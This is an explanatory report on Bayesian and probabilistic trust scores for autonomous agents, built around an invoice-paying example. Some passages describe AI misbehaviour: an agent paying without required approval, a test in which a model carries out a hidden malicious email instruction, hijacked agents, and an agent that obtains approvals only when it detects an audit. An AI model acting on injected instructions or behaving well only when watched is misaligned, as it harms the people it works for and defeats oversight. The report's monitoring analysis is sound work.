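# Dynamic trust scores for autonomous agents: Bayesian and probabilistic methods

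## Agents, their records and the idea of a running score

A dynamic trust score is a number that estimates how far people can rely on an autonomous agent, and it changes as the agent acts. An autonomous agent is a software system or robot that chooses and carries out actions with little or no step-by-step human direction. Many recent agents run on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write text, including commands that operate other software. A company that lets an agent change a database or spend money can use a score to keep track of how well the agent behaves.

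Trustworthiness and trust are different, though people mix them up in everyday speech. Trustworthiness is how reliably an agent does what people rely on it to do in given circumstances, while trust is an attitude of whoever relies on it. The two don't always match, since a manager might approve a careless agent's work without checking it or double-check every line from a careful one. A trust score estimates trustworthiness from evidence, in the hope that people will base their trust on the estimate.

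Suppose an agent pays a company's supplier invoices. It reads each invoice, checks it against the company's records and sends the money. Some payments first need approval from a particular person or office, and a violation is a payment the agent makes without the required approval. This is a realistic job, since *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a business system that, among other things, reads invoices, spots duplicates, validates the data and makes payments.

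### One invoice, five stages

Five stages connect what the agent does to what it may do next: action, record, evidence, score and permission.

*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) gives a detailed synthetic example of an action. A clerk gives an agent a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm. In the paper, the agent only checks the invoice and the clerk submits the payment, but this report assumes the agent also makes the payment. The agent opens the company's written procedure, which prescribes a standard path for professional services under $50,000. It finds the supplier on the approved list with a low risk rating. The purchase order matches the invoice amount, the contract is active, and the budget has $127,500 left. The accounts-payable manager approves, and the agent pays the invoice.

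The company had lowered the threshold to $25,000 in October 2024, but nobody had updated the procedure since January. The payment also lacked the required approval from the Procurement Office. An internal audit later found the violation.

The second stage is telemetry, the stream of records about an agent's actions, their results and the circumstances in which it acted. In this run all five lookups succeeded, so an error monitor would have had nothing to report. But the results contained signs of trouble. The supplier's entry was flagged for procurement review, and the purchase order listed procurement approval as pending. The agent retrieved both fields but passed over them, because the procedure did not include a step to check them.

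Whether a log holds such details depends on its configuration. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft open standard for agent telemetry, has fields for the agent's version, the model it runs on and the type of any error. The messages that carry tool calls and their results are opt-in, with a warning that they probably contain sensitive information. A company that does not turn them on could have a record that the agent ran without errors but no record of the pending approval.

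A log entry becomes evidence when someone judges it against a question, in this case whether the payment had the required approval. That judgement requires the amount, the policy in force that day and the approval records. The agent's own account of its work can't settle the matter. In one version of the invoice-matching task in *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents, the accounting system returns "submitted" after the agent's first posting, but only the ledger shows the true state. The benchmark grades the invoices that the agent actually posted. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a scheme that changes an agent's trust value only after an outside party has judged an outcome. Such judgements can be slow. Until the audit came in, a scorer that treated the absence of a reported problem as success would have counted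 the $45,000 payment in the agent's favour.

### From evidence to a score: Bayes' rule

A probability here is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, that something is true given what someone knows. The agent either follows the outdated procedure or it doesn't, but auditors who haven't checked can still assign a probability that it does. Their probability before considering a piece of evidence is the prior, and their probability afterwards is the posterior.

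Bayes' rule gives the step from one to the other, and it is shortest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the auditors consider only two hypotheses, that the agent follows the current policy or that it follows the outdated procedure, and give the second a prior probability of 0.1. They pull one payment of between $25,000 and $50,000 and find no procurement approval. Under the outdated procedure, a missing approval should be common, say 60% of the time (in the other cases Procurement happened to approve the purchase anyway). Under the current policy, it would happen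 only by mistake, say 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.02 = 30, so the posterior odds are 1/9 × 30, or about 3.3 to 1. This one payment raises the probability that the agent follows the outdated procedure from 0.1 to 0.77.

To get a score from this, the auditors have to choose an event whose probability it will measure, such as the agent's next payment in this range having its procurement approval. With that choice, the score before the audit was 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.40, or about 0.92. After the audit it is 0.23 × 0.98 + 0.77 × 0.40, or about 0.53.

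The posterior then serves as the prior for the next payment. If that payment has its approval, the likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.98, roughly 0.41, and the score recovers to 0.65. Three approved payments in a row would bring it to 0.87. Multiplying the ratios assumes that, once the agent's rule is known, one payment gives no further information about another. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (Liu, 2018) showed that several classic trust models are special cases of this cycle. Liu's general version also allows trustworthiness to change between observations.

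Neither the old rule nor the new one sends payments under $25,000 to Procurement, so both hypotheses predict the same behaviour, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Even if the agent paid ten thousand small invoices flawlessly, the auditors would learn nothing about which threshold it uses. A scheme that adds a little trust for every clean payment would still raise the agent's score each time.

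### From a score to a permission

The last stage uses the score to decide what the agent may do. In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) built a software layer between a language-model agent and its tools that decides on each request. Their sample policy for a banking agent allows it to send money only while its score is at least 0.8.

The score starts at 0.8. A normal outcome closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1, and an anomaly cuts the score by 30%, so three anomalies in a row lower it to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. By default, the agent loses its authority to change things after the second anomaly. After the third, it loses all its permissions and the system isolates it.

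Under the sample policy, though, a single anomaly stops payments. Raising the score from 0.56 back to 0.8 takes 79 normal outcomes in a row, compared with three approved payments for the auditors' score above. An agent that makes a request too early lowers its score further, because the system counts each refused request as another anomaly.

Some of that difference comes from purpose. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wanted to contain an agent that an attacker may have hijacked, so it makes sense for their score to fall quickly and rise slowly. But the 30% and the 1% are settings, and when they varied the settings one at a time, the agent was isolated after anywhere from one to ten anomalies. The auditors' 60% and 2% are also guesses, but about how agents behave, so a large enough sample of payments could prove them wrong.

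An agent's permissions also affect what later goes into its record. If the company responds to a low score by letting the agent only draft payments for a person to release, the record will from then on contain drafts, and there will be no new evidence about whether the agent pays without approval.

### Why the score has to keep moving

Testing an agent only before release is simpler than keeping a running score, but even a thorough test can't account for later changes in what the agent is allowed to do. In September 2024, a test would have correctly passed the agent for handling an invoice like the $45,000 one without Procurement. In October the same behaviour became a violation, although the agent had not changed.

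Usually the agent changes as well. Its operator switches to a new model, connects another tool or gives it a new kind of task, and the old test no longer describes the current system. The facts of a single job can also change while the agent is working on it. In another version of the invoice task in *AGIBenchmark*, someone corrects a delivery receipt partway through to account for rejected units, and an invoice that used to match no longer does.

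*KYA* (2026), which proposes a trust layer for autonomous systems, first gives each agent a static score based on what the agent could do, given its definition. Two agents with the same static score can behave very differently. One may sit idle while the other tries to use a privileged tool fifty times in an hour, and only records from live operation will show the difference.

A weakness of running scores is that they often fall only after a violation has happened. The company can tolerate one consulting bill that skipped Procurement, but if an action can't be undone, the first bad outcome comes too late to be useful as evidence, so the company has to rely more on testing beforehand. When circumstances change, someone must also decide how much of the old record still counts. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, an agent starts again at a neutral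 0.5 in each new field, so an excellent record in coding doesn't count the first time it handles a medical question.

### Where the idea came from

In his doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Marsh (1994) set out a way for artificial agents to calculate how much to trust each other. He distinguished three kinds of trust. Basic trust is an agent's overall disposition after all its past experience, general trust is its trust in one other agent, and situational trust is its trust in that agent for a particular job. As an example of situational trust, Marsh wrote that he would let his brother drive him to the airport but not fly the plane.

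Marsh's values run from −1, for complete distrust, up to but not including +1. He left out +1 because blind trust involves no weighing of evidence and so, in his view, isn't trust at all. He also used thresholds for deciding whether to cooperate, much as the banking policy uses 0.8. His statement that the values represent subjective probabilities of trustworthy behaviour doesn't quite work, since half of his scale is below zero and a probability can't be negative.

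The problem became practical around 2000, because strangers had started trading online. Momani and Challa (2010) describe in *Survey of Trust Models in Different Network Domains* how marketplaces such as eBay kept reputations in one central place. Peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers deal with each other directly, had no such centre, so users kept their own records of their peers and exchanged reports. Some of the early calculations were crude, and one peer-to-peer scheme did little more than summarise complaints. The beta reputation system gave the practice a statistical basis by turning counts of good and bad dealings into a probability.

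Researchers on multi-agent systems developed richer models in the same years. *Explaining Reputation Assessments* (Nunes, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) summarises three of them. ReGreT combined an agent's own experience with other agents' reports and with the social structure around them. FIRE added agents' roles and the references they can present. TRAVOS estimated the probability that the next interaction would succeed, and discounted witnesses whose earlier reports had proved inaccurate.

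Nunes and colleagues also separate trust based on credentials, such as certificates and digital signatures, from trust based on past behaviour. Credentials proved insufficient in sensor networks, which are large collections of small, cheap wireless devices, often left unattended in hostile places. Momani and Challa point out that a malicious device may hold valid cryptographic keys, and that cryptography does not protect against a faulty device. A device's neighbours therefore have to watch what it does. Later work applied the same reasoning to teams of robots, and it also holds for the invoice agent, because the bank would have accepted its credentials for the $45,000 payment.

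Since about 2025, most new work has concerned language-model agents, and much of it builds directly on the older models. *Σ-Mem* (2026), a system that records how reliable each agent in a team has been, describes itself as a successor to ReGreT, FIRE and TRAVOS. *OpenKedge* (2026) attributes the renewed interest to the randomness in language models' reasoning, and warns that greater trust between agents speeds up their joint work but also gives an attacker more to exploit. *DynaTrust* (2026) addresses both the randomness and the risk of attack. It treats trust as a probabilistic belief, so that one stray error need not ruin an agent's reputation, and it gives bad behaviour much more weight than good, so that an agent that turns malicious after a long period without trouble loses trust quickly.

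## What a trust score is a probability of

In the invoice example, the auditors' 0.92 was the probability that the agent's next payment of between $25,000 and $50,000 would have its procurement approval. Many published trust scores also run from 0 to 1 but are not defined as the probability of a particular event. Whether to read them as probabilities depends on what trust is and on what the scorer has measured.

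### Trust, reliance and verified identity

People can rely on an agent without trusting it. Relying on it means acting in a way that succeeds only if the agent does its part. A clerk whose company has shut down every other way of paying suppliers relies on the invoice agent, even if he thinks it is careless. A manager can also trust a new agent before relying on it for any work.

Verified identity, by contrast, is proof of which agent is acting and who answers for it. Scoring needs this proof so that records are attached to the right agent. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (AGTP-TRUST; Hood, 2026) is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is one person's proposal, not an adopted standard. It gives each agent a tier, which reflects how strong the proof of its identity is, and a separate trust score for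 its behaviour. An agent in the top tier can have a score of 0.30, while one with no cryptographic proof of identity can have 0.85.

### The argument that trust is a probability

The usual starting point is an essay from 1988 by the sociologist Diego Gambetta. In a passage that Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, quote from it, he writes that to call someone trustworthy is to put a high enough probability on their doing something beneficial to us, or at least harmless, that we would consider cooperating with them. Applied to agents, the argument has three premises:

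1. Relying on an agent is a choice under uncertainty.
2. A rational person measures uncertainty with probability.
3. The uncertainty is about an event that someone can specify.

If all three hold, then what a company needs from a trust score is the probability of that event.

Relying isn't always a choice, as the clerk shows. Allegra Lab's *Trust a pragmatics of social life* includes the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's remark that people simply expect politicians to try to avoid war and cars not to break down. But the company did choose to deploy the invoice agent, and it decides every day how many of the agent's payments a person should check. A score is meant for whoever makes these decisions, but it can't settle them alone. Castelfranchi and Falcone point out that the possible damage may be so great that a person refuses the risk, however unlikely the failure and however large the benefit.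 A company might let an agent with a score of 0.99 pay a $45,000 bill but not let it pay for an acquisition at the same score.

The best-known argument for measuring uncertainty with probability is that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability should be willing to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a manager is 0.7 sure that the next payment will have its approval and 0.5 sure that it won't, which adds up to 1.2 instead of 1. He should be willing to pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if the approval is there, and $0.50 for one worth $1 if it isn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so he spends $1.20, gets $1 back and loses $0.20 whatever the agent does. If his degrees of belief obeyed the rules of probability, no set of bets that he thought fair could guarantee him a loss.

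Furlong, writing about trust in economics, notes that the calculative view assumes people can attach a probability to any future event, and that this probability captures every belief that matters to the decision. People who find some of the calculations too hard, even when they have the information, must trust in some other way. This is a problem for the calculative view as a description of human trust, but less of one for a scoring program, which can do the arithmetic.

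A single trust score doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A score of 0.5 could belong to an agent with no record or to one that has handled 500 of 1,000 payments correctly. The expected loss on one more payment is the same for both, so the difference doesn't affect a decision about that payment alone. It does affect whether the company should run ten more test payments, because ten results could change the new agent's score a lot but would hardly change the other's. To represent this difference, the scorer has to keep a whole probability distribution over the agent's unknown success rate instead of just the average.

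The weakest premise is that someone can specify the event. eSSIF-Lab's *Trust level*, a glossary entry, defines a trust level as a degree of belief in a statement that can be true or false. That seems right, but the entry's example is the statement that the US president makes the right decisions, and it is hard to see who could determine whether that is true. The statement "the agent is trustworthy" has the same problem, whereas an auditor can check whether the agent's next payment has the required approval.

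People also can't list in advance everything they rely on an agent not to do. The invoice agent might obtain every approval and still email one supplier's bank details to another, and a score for missing approvals would not change. So the argument holds only for failures that someone has defined.

### Same probability, different causes

Castelfranchi and Falcone object that even a well-defined probability leaves out things people need to know. Suppose three invoice agents each have a 0.9 chance of making the next payment properly. The first misreads the policy, so the company should rewrite its instructions. The second reads the policy correctly but skips the approval when a supplier presses for payment, so the company should restrict or replace it. The third does nothing wrong, but the approval system loses one request in ten, so the company should repair that system. The first problem is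 competence, the second is willingness and the third is circumstances, but all three agents have the same score. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that, at equal risk, someone might give a very hard job to a colleague they believe in but refuse to give an easy one to a colleague they doubt.

Much of the reply comes from their own model, which defines the degree of trust as the product of three strengths of belief: that the other party has the opportunity to act, that it is able to, and that it will. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.97, the product is about 0.90. They assume that the three are independent, but a scorer doesn't have to. The scorer can estimate the probability that circumstances allow the job, then the probability that the agent is able to do it in those circumstances, and then the probability that it does the job given both. The product of these is exactly the overall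 probability. The objection is therefore a good reason to publish the parts alongside the total. Some formal work already separates them. For example, the temporal logic PRTL* has one operator for trust in competence and another for trust in disposition.

Part of the objection still holds. Castelfranchi and Falcone imagine an anxious father whose daughter is out with a young man. He asks his son, who goes to the same school as the man, about the man's character and upbringing, rather than for a probability of assault. He has no interest in the colour of the man's car. Bayes' rule can express this by giving the car's colour a likelihood ratio of about 1, but the father needs some theory of what makes people dangerous to arrive at that ratio. The auditors likewise took their 60% and 2% from a theory of how an agent with an outdated procedure would behave. They would also need a theory to predict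 what happens after a change. If the company shortens its payment deadlines, the agent that gives in to pressure will probably get worse, while the one that misreads the policy may not change.

### Trust and good will

Some philosophers raise a different objection, which is that trust isn't a prediction. According to the legal essay *Should we trust in trust*, Annette Baier defined it as expecting the other party's good will. Her best-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose daily walk was so regular that his neighbours could set their clocks by it. If he had overslept one day, they would have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because they had only relied on his habits. The political theorist Russell Hardin also thought trust was about motives, but he looked to interests instead of good will. In his view, we trust someone when we believe they have their own reasons to take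 our interests seriously, such as wanting the relationship to last.

On either account, a high probability of good behaviour isn't enough for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust treats competence and willingness as clear conditions of trustworthiness, and leaves open whether the right motive is also required. Origgi's *On the Duty to Trust and the Duty to be Trustful* adds that trust puts pressure on people. Someone who knows that a friend trusts them feels they ought to live up to it, and a forecast of their behaviour wouldn't create that feeling.

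One reply is to stop calling the number a trust score. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree with the economist Oliver Williamson that if trust were only subjective probability, the term would be redundant. A company that wants to know how many payments will go wrong could call its number a reliability score and lose nothing. It can also leave open whether software is capable of good will, since payment records wouldn't settle that anyway. In *Trust*, a later handbook chapter, Castelfranchi and Falcone allow that people can trust instruments and technologies.

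But a scorer can't ignore motives altogether, because they affect predictions. Suppose one agent obtains approvals because its instructions require them, and another does so only when it detects an audit. Their records will be identical while the audits continue, but the second agent will stop obtaining approvals once they end. A scorer who doesn't know why an agent behaves well should be wary of extending its score to circumstances the record doesn't cover.

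### The well-formed score

These arguments suggest a standard form. A well-formed trust score is the probability that agent A avoids event E in context C over horizon H:

score = P(A avoids E during H, given C and the evidence so far)

For the invoice agent, A is a particular configuration of model, instructions and tools. E is a payment made without the required approval, whether or not auditors discover it. If E counted only discovered violations, the score would improve whenever auditors checked fewer payments. C might be invoices for professional services between $25,000 and $50,000 under the current policy. H could be the next payment, the next hundred or the next month.

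The horizon makes a large difference. An agent with a steady violation rate of 1% has a 0.99 chance of making one payment without a violation but only a 0.37 chance of making a hundred. When the rate itself is uncertain, the scorer can't just multiply the single-payment scores together. The payments share a cause, since an agent that follows the current policy will probably get all of them right. The auditors' score for one payment was 0.92, and 0.92 cubed is 0.78, but their probability that three payments in a row would have approval was 0.9 × 0.98³ + 0.1 × 0.40³, or about 0.85.

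The score depends just as much on context. Suppose 95% of the company's invoices are for less than $25,000 and never need Procurement, while the rest fall in the range the auditors looked at. Across all payments, the score for missing procurement approvals would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.92, or 0.996. This average would almost completely hide the problem with the larger invoices.

An agent that never pays anybody also avoids E, because it never pays without approval. The company therefore needs a second score for another event, such as an approved invoice still being unpaid after thirty days.

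The main advantage of this form is that the score can turn out to be wrong. If two scorers give 0.92 and 0.80 for the same agent, event, context and horizon, they disagree about how likely the event is, and later payments will help show which was closer.

### Three published scores

AGTP-TRUST sets requirements for a trust score but never defines what the score measures. The score must be between 0 and 1 and include the time it was computed and the issuer's signature. Hood recommends that new agents start in a neutral band from 0.40 to 0.60. He also recommends a maximum age for scores, ranging from 30 seconds for an agent that makes a purchase to 24 hours for one that only reads information. He deliberately leaves out the formula and compares issuers to credit bureaus, whose formulas are trade secrets.

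Comparing an agent's trust score to a credit score doesn't help much. A credit score's formula may be secret, but the score predicts a specific event, roughly whether a borrower will fall seriously behind on payments within the next couple of years, and lenders can check it against what borrowers do. Hood's example of an agent's score is 0.78, with listed parts of 0.95 for provenance, 0.80 for attestation (technical evidence about how the agent runs), 0.70 for behavioural history and 0.85 for compliance. The parts average 0.825, but the draft allows issuers to combine them however they like, and infinitely many sets of weights would produce 0.78. No set of weights would make the score mean that the agent has a 78% chance of doing any particular thing.

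The neutral band also makes sense only if the score is an index. If 0.5 were the probability that the invoice agent avoids a violation on its next payment, no company would deploy it. If similar agents violate the rule once in a thousand payments, a new one should start near 0.999. Hood separates identity from behaviour, but his provenance component includes how the agent proved its identity, so two agents that behave identically could get different scores.

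The age limits apply to the score's computation, not to the evidence behind it. An issuer could have recomputed the invoice agent's score 30 seconds before the $45,000 payment, and the result would still have included nothing from an audit that hadn't happened yet. Hood calls the draft an early one, though, and he urges issuers to publish their methods and prefers observed behaviour to compliance with the issuer's own policies.

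*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) grades a recorded run on ten components, each from 0 to 100, and adds them up with fixed weights to get a composite score. Following the user's instruction and getting correct results from tools count for 15% each, security counts for 8%, and sticking to the expected course of the run counts for 6%. With these weights alone, an agent that scored 0 on security and 100 on everything else would get 92. To prevent this, *AgentAudit* caps the composite at 30 if the grade for security, faithfulness to tool results or execution integrity is 29.9 or below. But if every other component is at 100, raising the security grade from 29.9 to 30 raises the composite from 30 to 94.4. A probability of harm seems unlikely to jump that much over such a small change.

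Nag and colleagues tested five models on nine tasks and had a judge model grade each run. One task was an email job with a hidden malicious instruction. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 on it, although the framework classed its behaviour as "unsafe compliance", which means understanding a malicious instruction and carrying it out. GPT-5 scored 30 and was classed as "safe by incompetence", which means avoiding harm only by failing at the task. A company worried about hijacked agents would want these two scores in the opposite order.

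The problem may be the classes rather than the scores. Both models also got "unsafe compliance" on a trip-planning task that contained no attack to comply with. Each model ran each task only once, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also came first overall. Nag and colleagues say the weights still need empirical calibration, but they would first have to choose an outcome for the composite to predict.

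*Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's trust score as a weighted sum of its recent behaviour, reputation among peers, past performance and compliance. With equal weights, an agent with 0.78 on every part scores 0.78. So does an agent with 1 on three parts and 0.12 on compliance, though most companies would want to treat the two very differently. Operators can also adjust the weights. If they raise compliance to 40% and give each of the other parts 20%, the second agent's score falls to 0.65, even though the agent has done nothing new. A probability should not change like this when the evidence and the question stay the same.

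Between observations, the score of Huang and colleagues also decays exponentially towards zero:

T(t + Δt) = T(t) × e^(−λΔt)

They intend this to stop old good behaviour from hiding a new problem. At an invented decay rate of 1% a day, an idle agent's score would fall from 0.9 to 0.8 in about twelve days and to 0.45 in about seventy. One of their sample access rules requires a score above 0.8. If the score is read as a probability, this decay would mean that an agent becomes almost certain to misbehave if nobody watches it for long enough. A lack of new evidence should make the scorer less sure, so the score should drift back towards the figure for a typical agent of that kind.

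A company can still use a composite score to decide which agents to inspect first. It can also turn the score into a probability by recording how often agents at each level go on to commit a particular violation, in a particular context and period. The number then gets its meaning from the record of violations, and the weights only sort agents into groups.

### Two meanings of calibration

Statisticians call a score calibrated if its probabilities match how often things go well, so that about 90% of the runs scored 0.9 succeed. Researchers who study how people use machines often use the word to mean that a person's trust matches the machine's trustworthiness. Either can hold without the other. Both fail if an agent handles 95% of payments properly but has a score of 0.78 and a manager believes it, because the score and her trust are both too low.

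Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to track both the person's trust and the machine's trustworthiness. Fifteen people each used a chatbot for one session of hiring, financial or legal tasks, which produced 144 logged steps. The trust score came first from a questionnaire, then from the person's ratings of the answers and decisions to accept or reject them. The trustworthiness score came from a hidden observer, who marked events as good or bad and rated their severity. The observer sometimes caused these events by planting flaws in the answers. The system recorded over-trust when the trust score exceeded the trustworthiness score by more than a small margin (0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task), and under-trust when it fell short by more than that margin.

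All fifteen sessions began in under-trust, before participants had asked the chatbot anything, because their trust scores started below the chatbot's score. The chatbot started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Participants started at 0.658 on average. Each participant's starting score was their average questionnaire answer, rescaled from a 1-to-7 scale, so they would have needed to average more than 6 out of 7 to avoid the under-trust label. Ding and colleagues also did not reverse the scoring of some questions that needed it, so participants who worried more about privacy were scored as more trusting.

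Timing caused another false alarm. In one legal session, the observer marked an answer as flawed, which lowered the machine's number to 0.492 while the participant's was 0.876. The log recorded over-trust, but the participant hadn't seen the answer yet. At the next step, after the participant rated it, their number fell to 0.650.

Some of the apparent successes are also hard to interpret. Corrections to the chatbot's answers narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust, but the observer entered each correction as evidence in the machine's favour, so the observer's number was bound to rise. Standard warnings on their own did not change the person's number on 21 of 26 over-trust steps. The study had fifteen participants and an observer chose when to intervene, so it can't show what works on people in general, and Ding and colleagues don't claim that it does.

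They acknowledge that nobody has validated the comparison between the two numbers. For the next version, they want the machine's number to start from its performance on the kind of task at hand, or for the system to report no mismatch until it has enough evidence. The well-formed score also suggests asking both sides about the same event. The company could ask the manager how many of the agent's next hundred payments in the $25,000 to $50,000 range will lack an approval, and compare her answer with the scorer's forecast. If she expects ten and the scorer forecasts two, the two estimates disagree about the agent, and an audit of those hundred payments would show which was closer.

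## Scoring by counting good and bad outcomes

The auditors' score of 0.92 came from two guesses about which rule the agent follows. If the agent had skipped approvals for some third reason, their calculation could not have accounted for it. A counting model can be used without a theory of what goes wrong, because it assumes only that every run has the same unknown probability of going well. The scorer estimates that probability from the numbers of good and bad runs.

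The best-known counting model is the beta reputation system. Jøsang and Ismail designed it for online marketplaces in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002), at a time when eBay added its users' ratings together. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) builds on it to rate language-model agents that pass messages to each other, and *MiniRep* (2026) includes it among the methods it compares for agents that debate. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a language model counts the good and bad events in a negotiation, and ordinary code turns the counts into a score.

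### From counts to a score

Let p be the unknown probability that a run goes well. Before any runs, the scorer uses the uniform prior, Beta(1,1), under which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible.

If the scorer knew p, the probability of a particular sequence with r good runs and s bad ones would be p^r × (1 − p)^s, because each good run contributes a factor of p and each bad run a factor of 1 − p. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this expression. Since the prior is flat, the posterior takes its shape from the expression alone:

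posterior density of p ∝ p^r × (1 − p)^s

A beta distribution, Beta(α, β), has a density proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). The posterior is therefore Beta(r + 1, s + 1). To update it, the scorer adds 1 to the first number after a good run and 1 to the second after a bad one. The score is the mean of the distribution:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

This mean is also the probability that the next run goes well, because that probability is the average of p over the posterior. So the score has the well-formed meaning from the previous section, with the next run as its horizon.

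Suppose the auditors now check 20 of the invoice agent's payments between $25,000 and $50,000 and find that 18 had procurement approval. The uniform prior works like one extra good run and one extra bad run, so the posterior is Beta(19,3) and the score is 19/22, or 0.864. The extra runs pull the score towards 0.5 from the raw success rate of 0.90.

One more approved payment would raise the score to 0.870, while one more violation would lower it to 0.826, a change about six times as large. Unlike the banking agent's 1% and 30%, this ratio comes from the record, in which violations are rare and therefore more informative.

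Jøsang and Ismail also allow an outcome to be partly good. A payment with the right approval but the wrong date could add 0.5 to both the good and bad counts. To combine reports from several people, the scorer adds their counts, provided no two reports describe the same payment.

They also let valuable transactions count for more, so that many trivial sales can't dominate a seller's rating. This is riskier because a weight meant to reflect a payment's importance counts as extra evidence in the beta distribution. If the company counted one large approved payment as 50 good runs, the agent would have Beta(51,1) and a score of 0.98 after a single observation.

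### The same score from ten times the evidence

Another agent has made 189 payments with approval and 29 without. Its posterior is Beta(190,30), and its mean is also 0.864.

The extra evidence narrows the credible interval, the range that contains p with a stated probability. The 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on either side, runs from 0.70 to 0.97 for Beta(19,3) and from 0.82 to 0.91 for Beta(190,30). The first agent could plausibly violate the rule on anywhere from 3% to 30% of its payments, while the second almost certainly violates it on between 9% and 18%. Ten times the evidence makes the interval about a third as wide, because the width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs.

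Multiplying the first record by ten, to 180 good runs and 20 bad ones, would give a score of 0.896. This is close to the raw success rate of 0.9 because the two extra runs from the prior make less difference to a longer record. When two agents have the same raw success rate above one half, the one with less history gets the lower score.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Few managers want to read a beta distribution. Subjective logic, a calculus for uncertain beliefs that Jøsang developed, turns the same counts into an opinion with three parts that add up to 1. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *A General Trust Framework for Multi-Agent Systems*, give the usual formulas:

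belief b = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief d = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 is the weight of the prior. For the agent with 18 good and 2 bad runs, belief is 0.818, disbelief is 0.091 and uncertainty is 0.091. For the agent with the longer record, they are 0.859, 0.132 and 0.009.

An opinion also has a base rate a, the probability the scorer would use with no evidence. The score is then b + a × u. With a base rate of 0.5, the first agent gets 0.818 + 0.5 × 0.091, which is 0.864 again. Anyone can convert the two counts to an opinion and back, but the opinion lets a reader see at once how much of the score comes from evidence and how much from assumption.

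Cheng and colleagues used opinions to score simulated vehicles driving in a close convoy, where an attacker could send the others false acceleration data. Each new vehicle started with no belief, no disbelief and full uncertainty. If it attacked at the start of its first trip, its score dropped very fast. A vehicle that attacked on its fifth trip, after behaving well, lost trust more slowly because its earlier good behaviour still counted. Counting past behaviour this way keeps one unlucky run from sharply lowering a reliable agent's score, but it also slows the drop in score when an agent starts to misbehave.

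### Certainty when outcomes are mixed

Subjective logic's uncertainty depends only on how many runs there are. Twenty good runs give 0.091, and so do ten good and ten bad. Wang and Singh, in *Evidence-Based Trust*, object that a mixed record should leave people less certain than a unanimous one. They define certainty by how far the posterior density f(p) has moved away from the flat prior, whose density is 1 everywhere:

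certainty = ½ ∫ |f(p) − 1| dp

The integral runs from 0 to 1. Any area where the density is above 1 is matched by an equal area where it is below 1, so the factor of ½ keeps the formula from counting the same shift twice. Certainty is 0 with no evidence and approaches 1 as the distribution narrows to a spike.

By this formula, an agent with 20 good runs has a certainty of 0.82. With 18 good runs and 2 bad ones, it is 0.69, and with 10 of each, it is 0.56. Certainty can fall as evidence comes in. After 10 good runs it is 0.72, but if the next 10 are all bad, it drops to 0.56. Wang and Singh prove that more evidence always raises certainty if the proportion of good outcomes stays the same, and that for a fixed number of outcomes, an even split gives the lowest certainty.

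"Conflict" may be a misleading name here. An agent that fails half the time will produce a record split about evenly between good and bad outcomes, and those outcomes don't contradict each other. Certainty is lower because a rate near one half is harder to estimate precisely than a rate near 0 or 1. With the uniform prior, the 95% credible interval is about 0.40 wide after ten good and ten bad runs, compared with 0.16 after twenty good ones.

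The simpler measure also has a mathematical defence. Muller's *An Unforeseen Equivalence between Uncertainty and Entropy* compares the predictions that two values of p, drawn at random from the posterior, give for a single run. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With natural logarithms, the average divergence is exactly 1 / (r + s + 2), half of subjective logic's uncertainty, whatever the mix of good and bad outcomes. The result surprised Muller, and he doesn't think his proof explains why it is true.

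So Wang and Singh's measure seems to reflect how much the scorer has learned about the rate, while subjective logic's reflects how much predictions for the next run still vary across plausible rates. A company deciding whether to run more tests could reasonably use either, although a credible interval would be more informative than both.

Wang and Singh also tested their measure on the ratings of five Amazon sellers, predicting each new rating from the earlier ones. For the first seller, their average error was 0.388, compared with 0.473 for the plain average and 0.557 for Jøsang's method, and the three methods ranked in the same order for the other four sellers. The test is weak evidence for their measure. They used belief alone as the prediction, without the share of uncertainty that the full subjective logic score adds back. Their belief value is also always lower than the seller's average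 rating so far, and since most ratings were high, it is hard to see why this should have made the predictions more accurate.

### A lower bound

Some scorers cautiously report only the lower end of an interval for the success rate, so that an agent with a short record scores low. The choice of interval matters most for the best agents. The usual textbook interval is the success rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n), where n is the number of runs. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that this interval shrinks to zero width when every run succeeds. An agent that succeeded in all three of its runs would therefore have a lower bound of 1.

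The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this. With q for the observed success rate and z = 1.96, its lower end is:

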